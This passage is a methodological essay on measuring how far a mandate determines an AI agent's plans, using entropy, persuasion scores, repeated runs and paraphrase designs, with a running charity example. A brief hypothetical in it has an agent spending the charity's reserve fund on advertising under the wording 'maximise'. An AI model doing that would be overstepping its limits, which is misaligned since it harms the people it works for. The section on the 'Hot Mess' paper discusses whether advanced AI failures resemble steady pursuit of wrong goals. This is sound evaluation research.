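$$\text{human contribution} = \frac{I(x,y)}{I(y)}, \qquad I(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y|x)}.$$

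Here $I(y)$ is the surprisal of the output when the model has no input, and $I(x,y)$ is the amount by which the input reduces it. Suppose the probability that an agent begins by recruiting volunteers is 1/64 without a mandate and 1/2 with the mandate. The surprisal falls from 6 bits to 1, so the human contribution is 5/6.

That seems to give the director too much credit. Her sentence narrowed 64 options to eight, which is 3 bits. Model B then narrowed the eight to two, which is another 2 bits, and chance settled the last bit. The ratio also counts the model's 2 bits as the director's, because the model applied its preference only after reading her sentence. The ratio measures how much the output depends on the input, and that dependence includes the model's habitual response to the input.

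Xie and colleagues tested the ratio on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents, with 2,000 items of each kind. They gave models the full text to polish, a summary, a title or, except for poems, only a subject. The ratio fell as the input became less detailed, as it should. They then had three people compare 1,500 pairs of outputs, and the majority agreed with the ratio's ranking in 95.93% of cases. However, every pair had a gap of more than 0.1 between its two scores, which excluded close cases. The annotators were also given a definition of human contribution that matches the ratio, so their agreement shows that people can apply this definition but doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

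With the same title as input, longer outputs had a lower human share, and so did outputs generated at a higher temperature. A harness that requires a more detailed plan would therefore lower the director's share without changing any goals. Most of the information in a text is in its wording. Even at half a bit per token, a 400-token plan contains 200 bits, while choosing among eight first subgoals takes 3. Anyone who uses the ratio for plans should calculate it from the probabilities of coded goals, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word each goal.

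An agent with no instruction at all is also an odd baseline. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, compare the true instruction with plausible alternatives instead. Their score is the logarithm of the output's probability under the true instruction, divided by its average probability under $K$ alternatives:

$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{p(Y|I,X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(Y|I_k,X)}.$$

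In this formula, $I$ is the instruction, $X$ is the material it applies to and $Y$ is the output. A language model writes the alternative instructions from $X$ without seeing $Y$. For the charity, they might be "cut our running costs" and "prepare the annual report". If "recruit volunteers" has a probability of 1/2 under the director's mandate and an average of 1/8 under the alternatives, the score is 2 bits.

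The choice of alternatives can change the score greatly. With instructions about accounting software, the average might be 1/64, and the score would rise to 5 bits. With "help more people in the town", the average might be 1/2, and the score would be 0. Kadasi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their variant, TSS++, uses alternatives that are hard to tell from the true instruction and adds a term for the quality of the output.

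They validated the scores indirectly, by using them to select training examples for three models of about a billion parameters or fewer and testing the trained models on four benchmarks. When they kept 5% of the data, one of their methods beat random selection in eight of nine settings. The best method's average gain was 0.7 points on a combined score of roughly 130 to 157. When they kept 15%, random selection or an existing filter did best in four of the nine. They picked the best of several methods after seeing the results, which overstates the gains. A score can also be useful for selecting training data without measuring what it is meant to measure. The idea of comparing a mandate with its near neighbours applies well to agents, but these results don't show that this particular score would work for them.

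### How far an instruction moves a model

A mandate can also change the whole spread of an agent's choices without changing the most likely one. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure such changes for factual questions. They put a sentence of context, such as a false claim about a country's capital, before a question and look at the model's distribution of answers. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ about an entity is

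$$\psi(c) = D\big(p(A|c,q) \,\|\, p(A|q)\big),$$

where $A$ is the answer and $p(A|q)$ averages over the possible contexts. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over those contexts, which equals the mutual information between context and answer, $I(C;A|q)$.

For an agent, the mandate replaces the context and the subgoal replaces the answer. An agent that wrote the same plan for "increase our reach", "cut our costs" and "prepare for the founder's retirement" would have a susceptibility of 0. If each of four equally common mandates always led to a different first subgoal, the agent's susceptibility would be 2 bits. Susceptibility is probably the most direct measure of how much instructions settle in general, as opposed to how much one instruction leaves open.

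Du and colleagues tested the scores on 122 kinds of fact with six Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. In every model, contexts that mentioned the entity in question were more persuasive than irrelevant ones for at least 95% of the open questions and at least 83% of the yes-or-no ones. The scores agreed less well with the models' answers. In one model, contexts that changed the answer to match their claim had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59% of the open questions, but for only 34% of the yes-or-no ones. The scores also varied little when the researchers reworded yes-or-no questions but much more when they reworded open ones, which is a reason for caution because a broad mandate is closer to an open question.

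Persuasion scores do not record the direction of a change. Suppose the director wants the agent to open the Saturday session. Under her original wording, the agent begins with the website in three quarters of runs and with volunteers in the rest. A new wording reverses these proportions. The divergence is 0.79 bits, and it would be the same if the change had gone the other way.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents the targeted persuasion score, which also measures whether a context moves a model toward or away from a target distribution. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted total of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, where the researcher chooses the weight of each move. The score is the distance to the target without the context, minus the distance with it. For the director, moving probability from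 the website to the Saturday session might have a weight of 1, and moving it from volunteers to the session a weight of 0.2, since volunteers and the session are both about helping more people. The distance to her target falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the new wording scores 0.4. The opposite change would score −0.4.

In one test, Nguyen and colleagues took 100 words with four senses each and wrote sentences that each fitted one sense. The score towards the intended sense was significantly positive in all but 31 of the 400 cases. In another test, they gave Qwen-2.5 models ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative. The score showed that the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. The models' most likely ratings did not reveal this difference.

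The targeted score needs a finite set of answers, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping free text into categories by meaning. A list of coded subgoals already provides this. Someone also has to decide how far apart any two goals are, which is harder, and the result will depend on that decision. Both papers also use the model's next token to approximate its answer, which doesn't work for plans because different goals can begin with the same word, as "recruit volunteers" and "recruit a new treasurer" do.

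### Separating meaning from wording

Researchers who study unreliable answers faced the wording problem before it came up for plans. A model that states one fact in ten ways looks uncertain if we count phrasings, so *semantic entropy* counts meanings instead. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure as sampling several answers to one question, grouping those that entail each other, and calculating the entropy over the groups.

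*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the measure, adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then estimates the entropy as the plain average of the groups' surprisals. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) correctly objects that this is valid only if the groups enter the average in proportion to their probabilities. In the pooled charity choices, the three subgoals have surprisals of 2, 1 and 2 bits, so their plain average is 1.67 bits. The true entropy is 1.5 bits because fundraising is twice as common as each of the others and should count twice as much.

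Discrete semantic entropy is a simpler version that avoids both this problem and the need for token probabilities. It uses only the share of answers in each group, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) explains. For plans, this is the same as coding the subgoals of repeated runs and calculating $H(G)$ from the counts. The grouping still needs care. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by their embeddings instead of by entailment, which risks confusing topic with aim.

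### Separating ambiguity from the rest

Semantic entropy gives one total, and the director may want to know how much of it comes from the word "reach". Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, answer this kind of question by clarifying the input in several ways. A model first writes a set of clarifications $C$, each of which settles the ambiguity differently. The researchers then add each one to the original input $X$, collect the answers $Y$, and split the entropy of the combined answers:

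$$H(Y|X) = I(Y;C|X) + H(Y|X,C).$$

Suppose the two clarifications are "reach means how many people know of us" and "reach means how many people we help". The agent always begins with the website under the first, and splits evenly between volunteers and fundraising under the second. If the two clarifications are weighted equally, the combined choices have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average entropy within each clarification is 0.5 bits, so the ambiguity of "reach" accounts for the remaining 1 bit.

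Researchers disagree about what the remaining 0.5 bits mean. Hou and colleagues treat them as an estimate of what the model does not know, assuming that ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues reply that an outcome can be random even when the input is unambiguous, in which case better knowledge would not remove the remainder. They are surely right about plans. Starting with volunteers may be as good as starting with fundraising, and an agent that alternates between them isn't missing any knowledge.

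Vashurin and colleagues keep the ambiguity term and divide the rest into randomness and disagreement between models. They tested the terms on questions with and without missing information, using five clarifications per question. They measured how often an underspecified question gets a higher score than a complete one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On passages with a key piece removed, the ambiguity term reached 0.77 to 0.79, only slightly better than total uncertainty measured without clarifications, at 0.73 to 0.78. On inherently ambiguous questions, it reached 0.60 to 0.67, while total uncertainty stayed at about 0.5. Broad mandates are more like the ambiguous questions, so the method should help with them but will make many mistakes.

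*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to find the source of the uncertainty from the answers alone, without changing the question. This takes less work, but Vashurin and colleagues point out that the distribution of answers does not determine the split. The same mix could come from a clear request with a random outcome, or from an ambiguous request with a fixed outcome for each reading. An agent may also settle on the same reading of "reach" in every run, a pattern known as semantic collapse, and then the answers show no uncertainty. Clarifications can still expose the ambiguity if they cover the readings that the agent ignores. A model that shares the agent's assumptions may miss those readings, so the charity's director should write some of the clarifications.

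### Where the estimates break

We have calculated the charity figures so far as if we knew the probabilities. In practice we estimate them from runs, and small samples bias the results in a predictable direction.

Entropy measured from a small number of runs comes out too low on average. Five runs can show at most five subgoals, so their measured entropy cannot exceed 2.32 bits, even if the agent chooses evenly among eight. When the number of runs $n$ is fairly large, a standard approximation puts the average shortfall at $(K-1)/(2n \ln 2)$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible subgoals. With eight subgoals and 50 runs, this is about 0.1 bits. More runs also reduce errors in grouping. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) finds that, for one clustering method, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups and falls in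 proportion to the number of texts.

Mutual information comes out too high, which is worse because it creates differences between models that don't exist. Suppose two identical models each choose evenly between the website and fundraising, and each is run twice. One may happen to pick the website both times and the other fundraising both times, which measures as a full bit of difference. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the measured mutual information is 0.28 bits, while the true value is 0. A good check is to shuffle the model labels among the runs many times and recalculate each time. Only the part of the original result above the typical shuffled result is evidence of a difference.

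Rare subgoals often do not appear in the sample. A subgoal that an agent chooses in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of being absent from 20 runs, so its absence is weak evidence that the agent never chooses it. Missing a rare subgoal has little effect on the estimated entropy, but it matters a lot if the subgoal is "spend the reserve fund".

The human-contribution ratio, the Task-Specificity Score and both persuasion measures require token probabilities, which are often unavailable for hosted models. Xie and colleagues found that another model's probabilities could be used instead. Using Llama-3, for instance, they ranked texts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the expected order of human contribution. This substitution works for large differences, such as that between a polished article and one written from a title, but it can't show what a particular model tends to aim at, because the substitute's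 probabilities reflect its own tendencies.

The alternative is to count repeated runs, which needs no access to the model's internals but can require many runs. It takes 191 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a subgoal with a probability of 1/64 even once, and many more to estimate that probability well. The 5/6 in the earlier example would therefore be hard to measure for an agent whose runs take hours. $H(G)$ and $I(G;M)$ depend mostly on the common subgoals, so estimating them takes far fewer runs than estimating a score for one unusual plan.

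The last problem, which more runs cannot fix, is that the human-contribution ratio can be very low for something the person explicitly requested. Suppose a model adds a newsletter to 95% of its plans for charities, whatever the mandate. When a director asks for one, the figure rises to 96%. The surprisal of the newsletter falls from 0.074 bits to 0.059, so her share is about 20%. The ratio is correct about what her request changed, since she would almost certainly have got a newsletter anyway. But it does not show that the newsletter was the model's idea and not hers, because a measure of influence cannot divide the credit for an aim that they share.

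## Repeating one instruction to one model

The entropies in the charity example depend on how often the agent chooses each subgoal, and the simplest way to measure this is to give it the same mandate many times. If the agent translates the leaflets in nine runs out of ten, that choice is fairly stable, but if it does so in only three, something that changes from run to run strongly influences the plan.

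### What stays the same between runs

A fair repeat uses the same mandate wording, model version, harness and settings, and the same environment, meaning everything the agent can read or change. The environment is the easiest of these to get wrong. If one run posts on the charity's social media page, the next run will find the post there and may plan around it. Every run therefore needs a fresh copy of the website, the mailing list and the shared folder, and a reset of the agent's memory to its starting state.

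The runs can still differ because of random token sampling, small numerical effects on the server, and anything the evaluator can't control, such as the results of a live web search. These differences can grow during a run. Suppose one run begins by searching for "charity marketing ideas" and another for "demand for debt advice by area". The first search returns articles about social media, while the second returns figures for the neighbouring town. Both plans then follow sensibly from what the agent read, although the runs diverged only because of a random choice of search terms.

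An evaluator can test for this by restarting the agent several times from the same point in a transcript. If ten runs restarted just after the demand search all open the Saturday session, the search results were enough to settle that choice. Abichandani and colleagues built their main measure, Recursive Semantic Divergence, on the same idea. It is the total disagreement to expect between two independent runs that start from the same point $s$:

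$$U(s,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, d(a_t, a'_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two runs' actions $t$ steps later. The distance $d$ is 0 for equivalent actions, 1 for contradictory ones and 0.5 for anything in between, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Applied to coded subgoals instead of actions, the measure could show when in a run the plan becomes settled.

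### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so repeated runs should be identical. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, checked this by running each of 20 questions five times. The agents' tools searched a fixed collection of texts, so the same query always returned the same result. The table gives the average number of distinct action sequences in five runs.

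| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

GPT-5 and Llama still varied at temperature zero, and since the tools were fixed, the cause was almost certainly on the servers. Abichandani and colleagues name limited numerical precision and hardware differences as sources of such variation. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. This changes which token is chosen only when two are nearly tied, but a different choice can change all the later text. Outside a laboratory, the tools' outputs vary as well.

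Sampling settings can also hide variation. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro initially produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs. The sequences began to vary only when Mehta also changed top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens.

A temperature of zero, even if it worked perfectly, would be a poor choice for measuring how settled a plan is. A model that gives "newspaper" a probability of 51% and "library" 49% would pick "newspaper" every time, and so would a model that gives "newspaper" 99%. The evaluator should repeat the runs at whatever temperature people use in practice.

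### Different actions towards the same goal

Mehta's main experiment used 200 questions from HotpotQA, each requiring facts from two different passages. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its answer. Four models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. On average, the ten runs of a question contained 2.3 distinct action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. This variation makes single runs unreliable for comparing models. When Mehta picked one run per question at random, the order of the four models by accuracy changed 29.3% of the time.

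The tendency Mehta reports for runs to split at the second step is mostly limited to Llama. Llama's runs had split by then on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5 and 18.8% for all four models together. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with Mehta's chart of half the questions, in which two Llama runs agree on the first step only 38% of the time. That would mean a split at the first step on at least 62% of those questions. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting actions.

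The runs differed in what the agent looked up and in what order. These are differences in means rather than goals, since in every run the agent was presumably trying to answer the question it was given.

The office tasks in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) are closer to broad mandates. Yagubyan ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools such as a calendar, an inbox and a contact list, which always returned the same output for the same input. Across the 1,140 runs, the choice and order of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments, or details an agent passes to a tool, scored 0.69. For example, two runs that email the same person with the same subject line but different messages share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5.

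Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, tool similarity fell to 0.79 and argument similarity to 0.52. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. This is weak evidence that runs are especially likely to diverge early, because they averaged only about two or three tool calls.

The scores of 0.87 and 0.69 don't measure the stability of the agents' goals and means, respectively. Emailing the newspaper and emailing the library use the same tool for different goals, and only the recipient shows the difference. Writing a date in another format changes an argument but nothing that matters. In the 15 clear tasks, the instruction stated the goal, such as a design review with Bob at a fixed time, so the differences were in means or were mistakes. The vague tasks left the agent to choose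 the goal, but the scores don't distinguish a new goal from a new search term.

Yagubyan argues that variation in arguments is harmless because it did not predict whether a run succeeded (the correlation was only 0.12). That seems right for the clear tasks. But for the request about tomorrow's meetings, any run that looked at the calendar counted as a success, so the scores couldn't show a difference in goals.

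### When every run picks the same reading

Some programming tools rely on the assumption that a vague instruction will produce varied results. They have a model write several programs for the same request and ask the user for clarification only if the programs behave differently. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*.

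Richter and Papadakis mainly used MBPP, a set of 378 short Python exercises, in versions with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Each model wrote up to 25 programs per exercise at a temperature of 0.8. They ran the programs on the benchmark's test inputs and grouped together those that gave the same output for every input. This is a good way to compare interpretations because it ignores how the code is written. Semantic collapse here means that all the programs fall into one group.

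The vague descriptions increased variation on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two programs differed on a random test input rose 2.79-fold. But all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP exercises, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, so the increase came from the remaining exercises.

One exercise was ambiguous even in the original benchmark. It asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Given the list 3, 7.5, "zebra", 5, the function could return three different results.

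| Reading of "maximum value" | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest whole number | 5 |
| Largest number of any kind | 7.5 |
| Last item in alphabetical order, treating numbers as text | "zebra" |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpreted the description as asking for the largest number of any kind every time, while the benchmark's tests expect the largest whole number. The samples therefore show 0 bits of uncertainty, although three equally acceptable readings would give 1.58 bits. The description did not specify which kind of number was meant, so the model's consistency must come from something else, perhaps a convention that most programmers share.

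The result also depends on the test inputs. For the list 3, "zebra", 5, a program that finds the largest whole number and one that finds the largest number of any kind both return 5. If all the test lists were like that, the two programs would look identical, and a model that alternated between them would seem to have collapsed.

A collapse is harmless if the model settles on what the user wanted, but on 23–55% of the underspecified MBPP exercises, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with roughly 10–16% on the original descriptions. Calling them wrong is a little unfair, since no model can reliably guess a deleted requirement, but in practice the user gets no warning. In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question only when its programs differed. This raised its success rate on the ambiguous exercises from 36.4% to 51.3%, but on 23.0% of them it returned a wrong program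 without asking.

### What ten identical runs establish

Suppose the agent chooses an interpretation other than its usual one with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that ten independent runs all give the usual interpretation is $(1-\varepsilon)^{10}$, which is about 5% when $\varepsilon$ is 26%. If ten runs all give the same interpretation, we can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the other interpretations have a combined probability below about 26%.

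Richter and Papadakis give the general formula. To show that the other interpretations have a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, with a risk $\delta$ of being wrong, the number of identical runs has to be

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05.

| Identical runs | Upper limit on all other interpretations |
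|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that takes "reach" to mean helping more people in one run out of five would still produce ten publicity plans in a row 11% of the time. In the coding study, the share of ambiguous MBPP exercises on which Qwen3-32B's programs all behaved the same way fell from 73.0% with ten programs to 23.8% with 25. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell only from 59.8% to 52.6%. Much of Qwen's apparent collapse to one behaviour therefore came from using too few samples, while most of Claude's did not.

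Lowering the limit to 1% is expensive even for short programs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for each of the 378 exercises would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents that work for hours would cost far more per sample.

The bound assumes independent runs. A provider that reuses stored answers could make a model look more consistent than it is, so Richter and Papadakis spread their requests over separate sessions and access keys. The bound also applies only to the exact wording, harness and temperature the evaluator used.

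Mixed results from ten runs are just as imprecise. If six plans out of ten include fundraising, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 26% to 88%.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If someone knows what the agent should have done, repeated runs can also show what kind of mistakes it makes. Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much individual results differ from their own average. For choices among a fixed set of options, one version of the split is

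$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

In this formula, $f$ is a list with a 1 for the option a run chose and a 0 for every other option, $y$ is the same kind of list for the correct option, and $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over all runs.

Suppose the charity's agent begins with the website in eight runs out of ten and with the Saturday session in the other two. The variance is 0.32 whichever one the director wanted, but the squared bias depends on which it was. If she wanted the Saturday session, the squared bias is 1.28, so variance makes up 20% of the error and the runs look like a consistent mistake. If she wanted the website, the squared bias is 0.08, so variance makes up 80% of the error and the runs look like an occasional slip.

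Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this kind of split to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. They asked whether advanced AI's failures would look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. Their tests included science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 samples per question. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. Their main results use a version of the split based on KL divergence.

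The share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's samples at their median length. The longer half still had a higher share of variance, although its accuracy was about the same.

As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger.

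In one of several replies on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a model with almost no errors can still have a high share of variance, while a rock is perfectly consistent. He also argues that the evidence on model size weighs somewhat against the claim that larger models are less coherent. A response from the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the finding about long tasks as their most robust.

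Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that critics were confusing how often a model errs with how much of its error is variance. The distinction is correct, but it supports RobertM's main objection. Even when variance makes up most of the error, the consistent part may still be too large to be safe, so the paper's prediction about advanced AI goes well beyond its evidence.

The finding about length could also reflect the questions and have little to do with the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Another reply, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

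Mehta's experiment shows that a model that behaves consistently can also make consistent errors. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers, 61% were on questions where its ten runs used at most two different action sequences, compared with 25% for Llama. These figures are based on action sequences rather than answers, so they are only loosely comparable with error-incoherence.

For a broad mandate, error usually can't be split into bias and variance, because there is no single correct plan from which to measure bias. Hägele and colleagues had the same difficulty with open-ended safety questions and reported only how much the answers varied. Even when there is a correct plan, bias does not measure how much the model contributed. If the agent produces a newsletter in every run, and the director is delighted with it but never asked for one, bias and variance are both zero even though the newsletter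 didn't come from her instruction.

### What repeated runs can show

Repeated runs show how consistently one model makes a choice under one set of conditions, but they don't show where the choice comes from, because the mandate, the system prompt, the files and the model's habits are the same in every run. If all ten plans include the newsletter, another hundred runs would give a better estimate of how often it appears, but any of the four could still be its source.

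Variation is more informative, but it does not prove that the mandate left a choice open. Agents answering HotpotQA questions, which have definite answers, still took different paths and sometimes gave different answers. If one charity plan calls for opening the Saturday session and another for translating the leaflets, someone has to judge whether both would satisfy the director. If both would, the mandate left that choice open, and the mandate, the harness and the model's habits together did not fully determine it.

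## Rewording the instruction and dividing the variation by source

The charity's director could as easily have typed "We're a small charity and we'd like a wider reach." If that sentence leads to different plans, some of what stayed the same across many repeat runs depended on her phrasing. Evaluators can check for this by rewording the instruction. If they also run several models on every wording, they can estimate how much of the variation in the plans comes from the model, the wording and chance.

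### What counts as the same mandate

Rewording an instruction tests sensitivity to phrasing only if the new sentence means the same thing. An agent that plans differently for "Grow our reach", "Maximise our reach" and "Look after our reach" is following its instructions, because the three set different goals. "Grow" calls for more reach than the charity has now, and a modest rise would satisfy it. "Maximise" sets no point at which the agent has done enough, which makes it easier to justify spending the reserve fund on advertising. "Look after" means protecting what exists, so a plan that keeps last year's callers would be enough.

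*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewording of a question as equivalent if the correct answer stays the same and nothing needed to find it is missing. The charity's task has a range of acceptable plans rather than one correct answer, so two wordings express the same mandate if the same plans would satisfy the director under both. "Increase" and "grow" pass this test, while "maximise" and "look after" fail it.

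A paraphrase of a vague mandate has to be equally vague, so the test also excludes rewordings that are clearer than the original. For example, "Get our small charity in front of more people" narrows "reach" to publicity, and the leaflet plan no longer fits. Keeping the vagueness is hard because people tend to clarify vague sentences when they rewrite them, and models probably do too.

One flawed prompt variant can distort the estimate of how much wording matters. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with five versions of the prompt. One version lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it broke off early. Without that version, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including it, with the broken-off responses marked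 wrong, would have raised the figure to 70%. Messing requires variants to have the same task, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring.

### Building and checking paraphrases

The writer can start by listing what a paraphrase must keep from the director's sentence: the charity is small, its reach should go up, and she has not said by how much or in which sense. The writer then changes everything else. Romanou and colleagues use three kinds of paraphrase, which might look like this for the charity.

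| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Different words | "Grow the reach of our little charity." |
| Different sentence structure | "Our charity is small, and its reach should increase." |
| Free rewrite | "We're a small charity and we'd like a wider reach." |

All three keep the word "reach", because any synonym would probably favour one of its meanings.

People should write at least some of the paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o wrote them, and most of the models tested lost little accuracy on them. Romanou and colleagues point out that the models may be robust to paraphrasing, but that a model's rewriting may also standardise the language and make the questions easier.

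Independent readers can then check whether the wordings are equivalent. Each reader can be shown one wording and a mixed set of plans and asked which plans would satisfy it, so that the answers can be compared across wordings. This is stricter than asking whether two sentences "mean the same", which tends to get a quick yes. Romanou and colleagues had three experts check questions with typos, missing small words, or split and merged words, and the experts gave the same verdict 89% of the time. A GPT-5 judge found that only five of 2,400 such questions had lost something crucial, usually because the change had damaged a phrase like "greater than". Readers of a vague mandate will probably agree less often, because they have no answer key to settle disputes.

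Back-translation is another check. One translator puts the new wording into Polish, say, and a second, who has not seen the English, translates it back. If "a wider reach" returns as "make the charity better known", the first translator has chosen one meaning, and the English wording may also be closer to that meaning. The check can miss real differences, since "grow" and "maximise" might both come back as "increase".

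The set of wordings also needs two controls. One is an exact copy of the original, which shows how much plans differ by chance. The other has a known change of content, such as "Look after the reach of our small charity." If the paraphrases change the plans no more than the copy does, but the altered instruction changes them a lot, the agent is responding to content and ignoring phrasing. If the altered instruction makes no difference either, stability across paraphrases is weak evidence that the agent responds to content, because it may be ignoring the instruction or the coding scheme may be too coarse to detect the change.

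Rewording a mandate to get around an agent's refusal is also risky. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international survey of values to language models. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, sometimes refused to say how important God is, so they first asked about "the role of God" instead. With that wording, the question had the noisiest answers of the ten. It dropped to sixth when they restored the survey's wording, and they concluded that their paraphrase had been hiding the refusals. If an agent declines to plan for the charity, the results should record a refusal.

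### Models, wordings and runs in one design

In a crossed design, every model receives every wording and runs several times on each. The score of a single run is then a sum of five parts:

$$Y_{mwr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_w + (\alpha\beta)_{mw} + \varepsilon_{mwr}.$$

Here $Y_{mwr}$ is the score of run $r$ of model $m$ under wording $w$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average score minus $\mu$, and the wording effect $\beta_w$ is the wording's average score minus $\mu$. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{mw}$ is the difference between the model's average score under that wording and the sum $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_w$. The residual $\varepsilon_{mwr}$ is the difference between one run's score and the average for its model and wording.

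Suppose a plan scores 1 if it starts with fundraising and 0 if it doesn't. Two invented models, C and D, start with fundraising at these rates:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Model D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The models' averages are 0.25 above and below the overall mean of 0.45, so the variance between models is 0.25². The wordings' averages are 0.15 above and below it. Adding the two effects predicts a rate of 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.85 for model C under wording 1. The actual rate is 0.9, which leaves an interaction of 0.05. The interaction is the same size in the other three cells. Within a cell, a score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The four cells have variances of 0.09, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, which average 0.16.

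| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0625 | 25.3% |
| Wording | 0.0225 | 9.1% |
| Interaction | 0.0025 | 1.0% |
| Run to run | 0.1600 | 64.6% |
| Total | 0.2475 | 100% |

The run-to-run share is large even though model C starts with fundraising three and a half times as often as model D. Each plan either starts with fundraising or doesn't, so scores vary widely from run to run unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. As with entropy, a preference that both models show in every run adds nothing to any of these variances.

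### Comparing whole plans

Most plans contain several discretionary subgoals, so comparing only the first leaves out the others. To compare whole plans, the evaluator can measure a distance between each pair. A simple choice is to list the distinct discretionary subgoals in the two plans, leaving out stated and required ones, and calculate the fraction that appear in only one plan. If two plans have six distinct discretionary subgoals between them and share two, the distance is 4/6, or about 0.67.

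Distances can replace scores because the variance of a score is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. The evaluator sorts the pairs of plans into four groups and averages the distances in each. With invented numbers:

| Pair of plans | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Same model, same wording | 0.40 |
| Same model, different wordings | 0.48 |
| Different models, same wording | 0.60 |
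| Different models, different wordings | 0.66 |

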